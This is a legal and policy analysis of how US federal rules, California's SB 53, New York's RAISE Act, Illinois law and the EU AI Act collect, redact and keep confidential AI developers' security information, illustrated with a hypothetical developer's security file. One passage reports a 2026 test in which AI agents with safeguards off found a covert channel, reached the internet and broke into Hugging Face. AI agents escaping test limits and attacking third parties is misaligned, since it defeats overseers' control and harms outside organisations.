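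Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar argument in November 2026. He said AI had not created new ways to attack, but flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" could now be found and exploited on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

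The predicted wave of attacks has not yet shown up in the figures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, while observers saw no comparable rise in attacks. Horne's officials had still seen no matching rise in exploitation in November. Attackers may be slow to adopt the tools, the companies' safeguards may be holding them back, or the attacks may have happened unnoticed.

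If safeguards are the main obstacle, they may not hold for long, because people can remove them from models they download and run themselves. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, a downloadable model with equal hacking ability would arrive between about March and June 2027. The institute warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, so the date could be much later.

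Agencies can use the same tools on their own systems, as the institute did on its research platform. Horne said AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster. But an agency still needs someone with the authority and money to act on the results. DHS testers reported critical flaws in the BioWatch portal in December 2016, but the portal was still outside the firewall the following July.

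## First US attempts to collect AI developers' security details, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the Commerce Department to make AI developers report how they protect their most powerful models. The order lasted less than fifteen months. In that time the department sent out one compulsory survey and proposed a permanent rule, and California's legislature passed a bill with different rules for handling the same kind of information.

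### What the order required

Section 4.2, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to describe:

- their current and planned training work, including the physical and cyber protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures that protected them;
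- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities in a model.

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, this covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

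The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. One section lets the President demand information from any person and inspect documents and premises. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of US industry's ability to support national defence.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys defence industries, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. The answers were meant to show the government some of AI companies' most sensitive projects, according to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump on remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

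At least some companies answered the survey. When Commerce published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, it wrote that BIS had "collected information" through the survey and excused companies that had already answered in full from answering again. It did not say how many companies had answered or name them. It put the number of companies above the reporting thresholds at "between zero and 15", a surprisingly wide range given that it had just surveyed the industry. Commerce may have kept the figure vague on purpose, because a precise one would have made it easier to guess which companies they were.

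The rule would have replaced the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. It would have applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to any person located in the United States. They would have had to report if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a computing cluster above a set speed. The rule left biological models for a separate survey.

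Each quarter, a company that had carried out either activity, or planned to within six months, would email BIS. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If there were fifteen of them, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time.

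Commerce justified the security questions mainly as a matter of military supply. It wanted to know which models were secure enough to build into defence products, because an enemy might disable or manipulate insecure ones. It also asked whether safeguards against theft were adequate. Commerce would have learned how well Larkfield guarded its weights, but the proposal set no security standard for developers to meet.

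### What Larkfield would have had to report

If Larkfield sent its notice on January 15, one of the four quarterly dates, and BIS replied the same day, Larkfield's answers would be due in mid-February, while the flaw in the backup service was still unfixed.

The questions would clearly have covered the first four entries in Larkfield's file. Encryption, limits on access and the alarm all protect the weights, and a company had to say who possessed the weights and where its large clusters were. But the questions about security were about measures a company had taken, so Larkfield could have left out the flaw. The same wording problem leaves unrepaired flaws poorly protected under the pathogen law.

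It is also doubtful that the rule would have covered the test result in entry 5. The rule defined red-teaming as a search for flaws in an AI system, and a contractor's laptop and a backup service are ordinary computing systems. BIS could have asked about both under a catch-all question on risks to national security. Otherwise, the reviewing agency would have received a description of the defences without the evidence that they had failed.

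### The secrecy clause

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have covered the answers. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* bars officials from publishing or disclosing information obtained under the section if the President deems it confidential or the company that supplied it requests confidentiality. BIS committed to treating everything submitted under the rule as confidential, so companies would not have had to ask.

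This clause is stronger than the pathogen law in several ways. Section 705(d) bans disclosure of any kind, not only under FOIA, so an official who described Larkfield's alarm at a conference would violate it. A wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The clause also protects an unfixed security flaw as fully as a description of encryption, because it does not distinguish between types of information or require a finding of danger.

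It probably qualifies as a withholding statute under FOIA's Exemption 3, because it requires officials to withhold information once a company has asked for secrecy. It predates FOIA, so the 2009 rule that new withholding statutes must cite Exemption 3 does not apply.

The President can lift the secrecy by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The clause does not require anyone to warn the company first.

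It is less clear whether the clause limits sharing with other agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred officials from disclosing information gathered by the Office of Price Stabilization "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992, and the general ban that remains does not mention other agencies. A court could read "disclosed" as covering them anyway, or it could conclude that Congress knew how to forbid sharing and chose not to. The question mattered in practice because BIS conducts industry surveys at the request of other bodies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

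### Storage, and what commenters objected to

Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Under the proposal, companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary BIS email address. An intruder with access to that inbox could have learned which companies planned large training runs in the next six months. BIS would have decided later how companies should submit their detailed answers, which left room for a safer channel. The proposed section set no limit on how long BIS could keep these answers, so the quarterly reports would have accumulated into a history of each developer's defences.

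Some commenters focused more on whether Commerce should collect the information at all. Omaar's (2024) *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, urged Commerce to withdraw the rule as an abuse of a Korean War-era law, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act*. Neither objection would have helped Commerce decide where to store the information it collected.

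The foundation requested records on the order two weeks after Biden signed it and sued on January 26, 2024, the day BIS issued the survey. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced the suit. The foundation wanted to know why the administration had invoked what it called emergency powers and did not ask for companies' answers, but the episode shows how quickly a new reporting scheme can attract FOIA requests. Its complaint about an emergency is weak as applied to section 705, which lets the President collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act and does not require an emergency. Its broader objection is more serious, because a quarterly duty with no end date, on companies that may sell nothing to the military, looks more like regulation than a survey of defence suppliers.

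### After the order's revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the proposed rule and the duty to submit safety test results stopped that day. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could survey AI developers again without a new law. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 relies on voluntary review instead.

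Commerce probably still has the survey answers it held when the order ended, given the limits on destroying federal records, but what it did with them is not publicly known. The answers are still confidential because section 705(d) protects information obtained under the Act, whichever order prompted the request.

The Act's expiry is a bigger threat to that secrecy. Most of its provisions end on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that are exempt, and the section containing the secrecy clause is not one of them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, which left it unclear whether the clause still bound officials who held the 2024 answers. A neighbouring section preserves prosecutions for offences committed before an expiry, but a leak during the gap would be harder to punish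 under the Act. FOIA's Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would still have applied.

The Act also leaves a gap, because the President may keep demanding information for two years after it ends but the secrecy clause has no matching extension. Taken literally, the government could compel a company to describe its defences after the promise of secrecy had expired. A court might well reject that reading, but a developer's lawyers would have to consider it.

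The stopgap funding law of September 2026 extended the Defense Production Act only until December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section-by-Section*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expires the same day, so two of the federal protections for a developer's security information could lapse together. A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and raise the maximum fine for leaking from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

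### California's SB 1047

While Commerce was drafting its rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* attributes the veto to "fierce industry opposition".

Under the bill, a developer would apparently have published its safety and security protocol, the written plan for keeping its models from causing serious harm, with sensitive passages redacted, while the state's Attorney General would have had access to the fuller text. The bill would have exempted that text from requests under California's public records law. The Texas disputes over pathogen records showed why the state would have needed its own exemption.

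### Filing under seal or publishing with redactions

The two attempts would have treated the Larkfield file quite differently. The last column below assumes that Larkfield redacts in good faith.

| Entry | Commerce's sealed questions | A published, redacted protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | Covered | Published |
| 2. Sites | Covered if the clusters are large enough | Mostly redacted |
| 3. Forty-one readers | Probably covered | Number published, team redacted |
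| 4. Alarm threshold | Covered | Redacted |
| 5. Test result | Covered only if BIS asked | Perhaps a line saying that Larkfield hires testers |
| 6. Open flaw | Covered only if BIS asked | Redacted until the repair, if mentioned at all |

Under Commerce's approach, the public would have learned almost nothing. The public did not even learn how many companies answered the survey, so nobody outside the government could judge whether the questions were good or whether anyone acted on the answers.

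Publication lets outsiders check a company's claims. If Larkfield announces that it encrypts its weights and a former employee knows otherwise, the false statement is on the record. But the company chooses what to redact, and it has as much reason to black out an embarrassing test result as a dangerous one. Someone with the full text has to compare it with the published version, and needs enough technical knowledge to tell which passages would help a thief.

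The original therefore still needs protection even when a redacted version exists, whether the government or the company keeps it. California's legislature returned to redaction with SB 53 in 2025. Congress could have combined the approaches by requiring companies to answer Commerce under seal and to publish a redacted summary. That would have meant more work for developers, and even a careful summary might have given a well-informed reader clues about the redacted material.

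## California's and New York's rules on redaction and confidential reports, 2025 to 2026

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed its successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. Like SB 1047, it requires developers to publish a safety document and lets them redact it, but it does not expressly give any official the right to read the redacted text.

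The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's security-related duties apply only to large frontier developers.

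### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act does not define "unreleased". The word most naturally means weights that nobody outside the company can download, which would include those of a model that customers use online. If a court read it to mean only the weights of models the company hasn't launched yet, the framework could omit the weights of the models in its main products.

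The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

Developers also publish a transparency report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report does not have to cover the protection of model weights, so the framework is the only document in which the act requires developers to describe their security publicly.

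### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

Two kinds of developer report go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

Large developers submit **summaries of risk from internal use** every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These cover their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they run themselves. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

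Any frontier developer must file an **incident report** within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use.

Neither report has to include a security file, so a thief who broke into the Office of Emergency Services would find far less than the intruder in the federal chemical plant system could have reached. But California also learns little about how well developers guard their model weights.

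The state might not learn of a theft. Under the act, stealing weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone copied Larkfield's weights through the backup service and nobody got hurt, Larkfield would probably not have to report it. If the theft later led to an injury, the thief could have had the model for months by then.

An incident in July 2026 showed how high California's threshold for mandatory reporting is. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased internal model, with some safeguards switched off. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said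 the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is plausible because most of the act's categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the remaining one, for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

GovAI, a research organisation, points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. If they had kept quiet, the state's reporting system might not have revealed the break-in.

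### The public records exemption and onward sharing

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports that employees make under SB 53's whistleblower rules. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access, and they found that these documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

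The exemption covers whole reports, including any harmless parts. But it only frees the state from having to release the reports, and the act sets no penalty for an official who leaks one.

The Office of Emergency Services must protect reports about internal use from intruders and let only staff with "a specific need to know" see them. The act does not mention encryption, monitoring or a date for deleting the reports. It has no matching rule for incident reports, although a report about an incident during internal use would presumably get the same protection.

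The office or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but may still send a report after doing so. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal use, which suggests that legislators meant them to stay where they were filed, though the act does not expressly forbid sharing them.

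The exemption offers less protection once a copy leaves the state's own agencies. A federal agency that received an incident report would have to process FOIA requests for it. The agency could not invoke Exemption 3 on the basis of a state law, so it would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. The California Legislature answers requests under its own open-records law, which SB 53 does not mention.

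The state office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule might report only to the federal government, and federal law would then determine who could read the report.

From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few developers that anonymizing the totals will not hide much, especially since an incident serious enough to qualify may already have been in the news.

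### How redaction works under SB 53

When a developer publishes a document that the act requires, it may redact passages where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

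The limit on the explanation makes sense because a detailed explanation could point a thief to the backup service, as an entry in a Vaughn index could.

Companies may not redact information because it is embarrassing, but until March Larkfield could redact its failed test to protect its cybersecurity. The trade secret ground is particularly flexible because a company can argue that almost any detail of how it runs its systems has commercial value.

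The act does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from first publication, a company could black out a passage for six years but have to keep the original for only five. If it then discarded the original, nobody could check whether the redaction had been justified.

### Who can see the unredacted text

SB 53 does not name anyone who may demand the unredacted version of a framework. The Office of Emergency Services has no role in reviewing frameworks, and only the developer checks its redactions before publication.

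The Attorney General could get the full text in a lawsuit, and perhaps earlier through general investigative powers. A large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The state could argue that a framework with unnecessary redactions does not comply. But it would first need a reason to suspect that the redacted passage was harmless, and the best evidence would be in the text it cannot yet see.

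An employee is the most likely source of that suspicion. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a suspected violation of the act. A protected employee who knew that Larkfield had blacked out a repaired flaw to avoid embarrassment could report it. Employees outside this fairly narrow group would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

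### Redacting the Larkfield file

SB 53 would not make Larkfield publish its six-entry security file. But suppose that Larkfield put the whole file into the security chapter of its framework and then redacted the chapter. A careful developer might publish this:

> We encrypt our model weights in storage and in transit. We keep working copies in three data centres, one that we own and two that we rent. (We have removed the locations, which would help an intruder.) Forty-one employees can read the weights in full. (We have removed the name of their team, because someone could use it to choose whom to bribe or deceive.) An alarm goes off when too much data leaves the weight servers. (We have removed the threshold, because a thief could stay below it.) In November, testers whom we had hired reached a weight server. (We have removed the route. We will publish a fuller account after we finish the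 repairs.)

An evasive developer might publish this instead:

> We protect our model weights with strong encryption, strict limits on access and continuous monitoring. Outside experts regularly test our defences. (We have removed further details to protect our cybersecurity.)

The careful version reveals that a way in existed in November. Most capable attackers would assume that anyway, but a more cautious company could cite cybersecurity and withhold the whole sentence until the repair. Larkfield also removed the detail that the testers needed nine days, because it gives some indication of how long an intruder might go unnoticed. Two honest security teams could disagree about what to withhold.

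Every statement in the evasive version could be true, and its single explanation for the omissions is partly correct, because some of the missing details would help a thief. But a reader cannot tell that the missing details also include the number of employees with access, which the careful version disclosed.

Larkfield could avoid even that explanation by deleting the last sentence. It would then have no redaction to justify and no unredacted text to keep for five years. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" security, and a general description with nothing specific enough to redact may satisfy that.

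SB 53 states that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. One developer's pledge of strong access controls, which graders scored zero in 2025, contained no numbers to redact. Anyone comparing frameworks therefore has reason to be wary of one without redactions, because it may come from a company that wrote down very little rather than from an open one.

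The act limits vagueness in one way, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If Larkfield said that outsiders regularly tested its defences but hid that the testers had reached the model weights, the Attorney General might call that misleading. Larkfield could reply that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence. The state would also need someone to tell it about the test.

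### New York's December 2025 version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), puts a much stronger check on redactions than California's rules do.

A large developer would have had to publish its safety and security protocol "with appropriate redactions" and send the same redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division. If either office asked, the developer would also have had to show it the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and could not have refused on trade secret or cybersecurity grounds. Officials could then have compared the two versions to see whether the company had redacted the public one to hide a danger or something embarrassing.

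The protocol also had to cover security more fully, describing administrative, technical and physical protections for all frontier models within the company's control, including protections against sophisticated attackers. The company had to keep the unredacted copy while it deployed the model and for five years afterward, which avoids California's uncertainty about when the retention period begins.

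The list of incidents was also broader. Theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, and the critical failure of a technical control all counted, even without a death, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report. Larkfield would probably have had to report a theft through the backup service, and might even have had to report the successful test in entry 5 as a failure of its controls.

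But the December text contained no exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law, the state's counterpart to FOIA. If the Attorney General had obtained Larkfield's full protocol and someone had requested it, the state could have withheld it only under general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The developer only had to "grant" officials access, so they could have reduced the risk by reading the protocol without taking a copy, though the act didn't require this.

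Hochul had signed the bill under an agreement with legislators to change it. In her signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she promised a new office to receive reports. The replacement bill followed on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

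The December version was due to take effect on its ninetieth day as law, about a week before Hochul signed the replacement. Officials may therefore have briefly had the legal right to see unredacted protocols, though probably no one used it.

### The March 2026 amendment

The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first version and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of California's definitions and its redaction rule, including the five-year retention requirement. It drops officials' right to see the unredacted text.

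| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for the unredacted text | Nobody named | Attorney General and emergency services division | Nobody named |
| How long the developer keeps it | Five years | While it deploys the model, plus five years | Five years |
| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it causes death or injury | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | If it causes death or injury |
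| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Records-law exemption for reports | Yes | None in the text | Yes, with a drafting flaw |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's framework requirement still differs slightly from California's in wording. It requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, including the security of unreleased weights. This makes the evasive Larkfield framework harder to defend in New York. It may also lead to more redactions, because a more detailed framework contains more information that the company would want to withhold.

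The new office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can make rules and, under the act, may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted versions. A developer would surely argue that the legislature had considered that power and removed it.

### Whether New York's filings are exempt

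Incident reports are clearly exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the quarterly summaries may not be. The exemption covers assessments of risk from internal use submitted under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The mistake probably came from copying California's law, which puts the same duty in its section on transparency.

A court would probably correct the slip, since the exemption would otherwise cover no summaries, and the legislature could fix it by changing one number. Another clause exempts "any report" that the office sends to another government body. Read literally, the two clauses could protect the Attorney General's copy of a summary while leaving the original open to records requests.

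A bigger gap is that the exemption does not list frameworks, presumably because the act expects companies to publish them. If the office later made a rule requiring unredacted frameworks, only the records law's general exemptions would protect the most sensitive document in the scheme. The December version had the same weakness.

New York's amended act also gives officials more freedom than California's law does to share information. The office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. It "may consider" the risks to cybersecurity and trade secrets, while California's officials must strongly consider them. New York's rule on access is also looser, requiring "reasonable" precautions where California requires "necessary" ones.

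Narayan goes further and proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would spare developers from repeating their disclosures and might be safer than email. But New York's exemption would not bind other states, and each state's own records law would apply to its copy, as the Texas disputes over pathogen records showed. An intruder who breached the shared platform could also find every participating state's reports there.

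### An office with one full-time employee

DIGIT, New York's new regulator, got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027, and that the Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

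The state can charge developers for the cost of running the scheme, in shares set by the Department of Financial Services. This gives the office a source of funding for secure storage and technical staff, which many agencies don't have. But because only a few large developers share the cost, they may press the state to keep it low.

Registration should also help New York avoid the trouble CISA had warning people after the chemical plant break-in. Each developer must give the office three named contacts, whom it could alert quickly if someone stole a report. The office must leave their details out of its published list of developers, but the act does not expressly exempt the registration forms from records requests.

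Hochul also announced a research centre on November 10, 2026, that will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems independently, according to the governor's announcement on SUNY's website, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Specialists like these could help the office judge whether a redaction was necessary, but the amended act gives neither the office nor the researchers access to the redacted text.

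### Illinois and federal preemption

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act creates confidential reporting channels, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, and is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

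DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that, apart from the audits, the three states' laws are very similar in scope and substance. The audits could change how much a redaction hides. An auditor who has to judge whether Larkfield follows its own framework has good grounds to ask for the unredacted text, and could become the first outsider with a regular reason to read it.

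Lawyers disagree about whether the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to one standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The national framework view is more convincing for published documents, because a company can put one framework on its website for all three states. But "patchwork" is closer to the truth for confidential reports, since California and New York each keep their own copies and have different rules on who may receive them, and a leak in either state exposes the same company.

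The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace state rules, and in December 2025 the president signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order does not itself override them, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which advised companies to assume that California's and New York's requirements remained fully in force. Overriding them would take further action by federal agencies, a court or Congress. When Hochul opened New York's registration portal in November 2026, she still complained that the federal government had failed to act.

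SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal contract that required secrecy could therefore limit what a company tells California.

If Congress preempted the states' reporting requirements, California's Office of Emergency Services would still hold the reports already filed and would need the exemption in SB 53 to keep them from the public. A court would probably find that the exemption survived preemption, because it regulates the state's own records and not the developers. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the federal law that preserves state confidentiality protections for reports filed before the law took effect.

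## The European Union's confidentiality duties for AI regulators, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires regulators to keep developers' documents confidential, protect them against intruders and delete them when they are no longer needed. California's SB 53 requires confidentiality and protection against intruders for some reports but sets no date for deleting them.

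The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), supervises general-purpose AI models in all 27 member countries. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the AI Office may still supervise companies whose models fall below the state thresholds.

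### Article 78

Article 78 contains the confidentiality rule. It binds the Commission, national regulators, the private bodies that certify products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, which reproduces the text. An outside expert whom the AI Office hires therefore has the same duty as its officials, whereas the US pathogen law binds only federal agencies. Article 78 asks all of them to protect five interests in particular:

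- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- effective enforcement of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

These are only examples, so a regulator does not have to decide whether an unrepaired flaw counts as a security measure. That question would be difficult for an agency applying the pathogen law to Larkfield's backup service. The flaw is confidential business information, and theft of the model might also threaten public security.

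The one exception is for trade secrets. A 2016 EU directive protects people who reveal them while exercising freedom of expression, or to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Someone who disclosed that Larkfield had lied about its November test might rely on that protection. Publishing the route through the backup service would be much harder to defend, because people can understand the lie without it.

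Regulators may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether Larkfield would notice a large theft. It needs to know that an alarm exists and whether testers have tried to stay below its threshold, but probably not that the threshold is 50 gigabytes an hour, which Larkfield could refuse to write down.

The words "strictly necessary" in Article 78 limit what regulators may ask for. The Act does not define them, so a company that wanted to delay a review could dispute each question. The argument on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that Article 78 favours secrecy is based on misreading the words as a limit on disclosure.

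Regulators must also adopt "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" to protect what they collect. The pathogen law's secrecy rule has no comparable requirement. However, Article 78 does not specify a technical standard, set a penalty for regulators that fall short, or require them to tell a developer if someone steals its file.

Regulators can still share confidential information fairly easily. Article 78 does not restrict the exchange of information and warnings between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission and member countries may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it adequately confidential. A US agency that received Larkfield's file this way would have to respond to FOIA requests for it, and would probably invoke Exemption 4.

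Under Article 78, when police forces build certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see them or any copy. The article gives no such protection to a company's account of how it guards its model weights.

### Documents from model developers

Much of Article 78 concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them, but it clearly covers models too. Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of model developers, each end by applying Article 78 to any information obtained under them, "including trade secrets" (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

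Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A company that must prove it meets that standard will have to describe its defences.

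The AI Office may not be the only body in Europe that holds that description. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's launch. The representative must also give the AI Office any other information it needs to check compliance, which could include details of weight security. Article 78's duty to delete applies to authorities, so it would not require the representative to destroy anything. If Larkfield appointed a small law firm, the firm might be easier to break into than the Commission.

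### What the Code of Practice sends to the AI Office

The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission released in July 2025. Most leading developers signed the Code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

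Signatories set a security goal, which names the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, and adopt measures to meet it. They describe both to the AI Office in two documents. The first is a framework for managing severe risks, which the AI Office must be able to read in full within five business days of its adoption. The second is a report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. It describes the security goal, every security measure in place and how the measures meet the goal. It includes any available reports by independent security reviewers, as far as the company's confidentiality agreements with them allow.

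The company may not redact the model report for the AI Office unless a national security law requires it. It can share the report through a link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company removes sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its defences. Unlike companies covered by SB 53, signatories do not have to mark or justify what they remove. But the AI Office has the full report and can compare it with the summary, which no California official has a stated right to do.

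Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A theft that harmed nobody might not meet that definition, but companies that signed the Code have still promised to report it.

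Under the Code, Larkfield would disclose the most dangerous entries in the file to the AI Office. The table below also gives the most likely reason for refusing a public request under the EU's records law.

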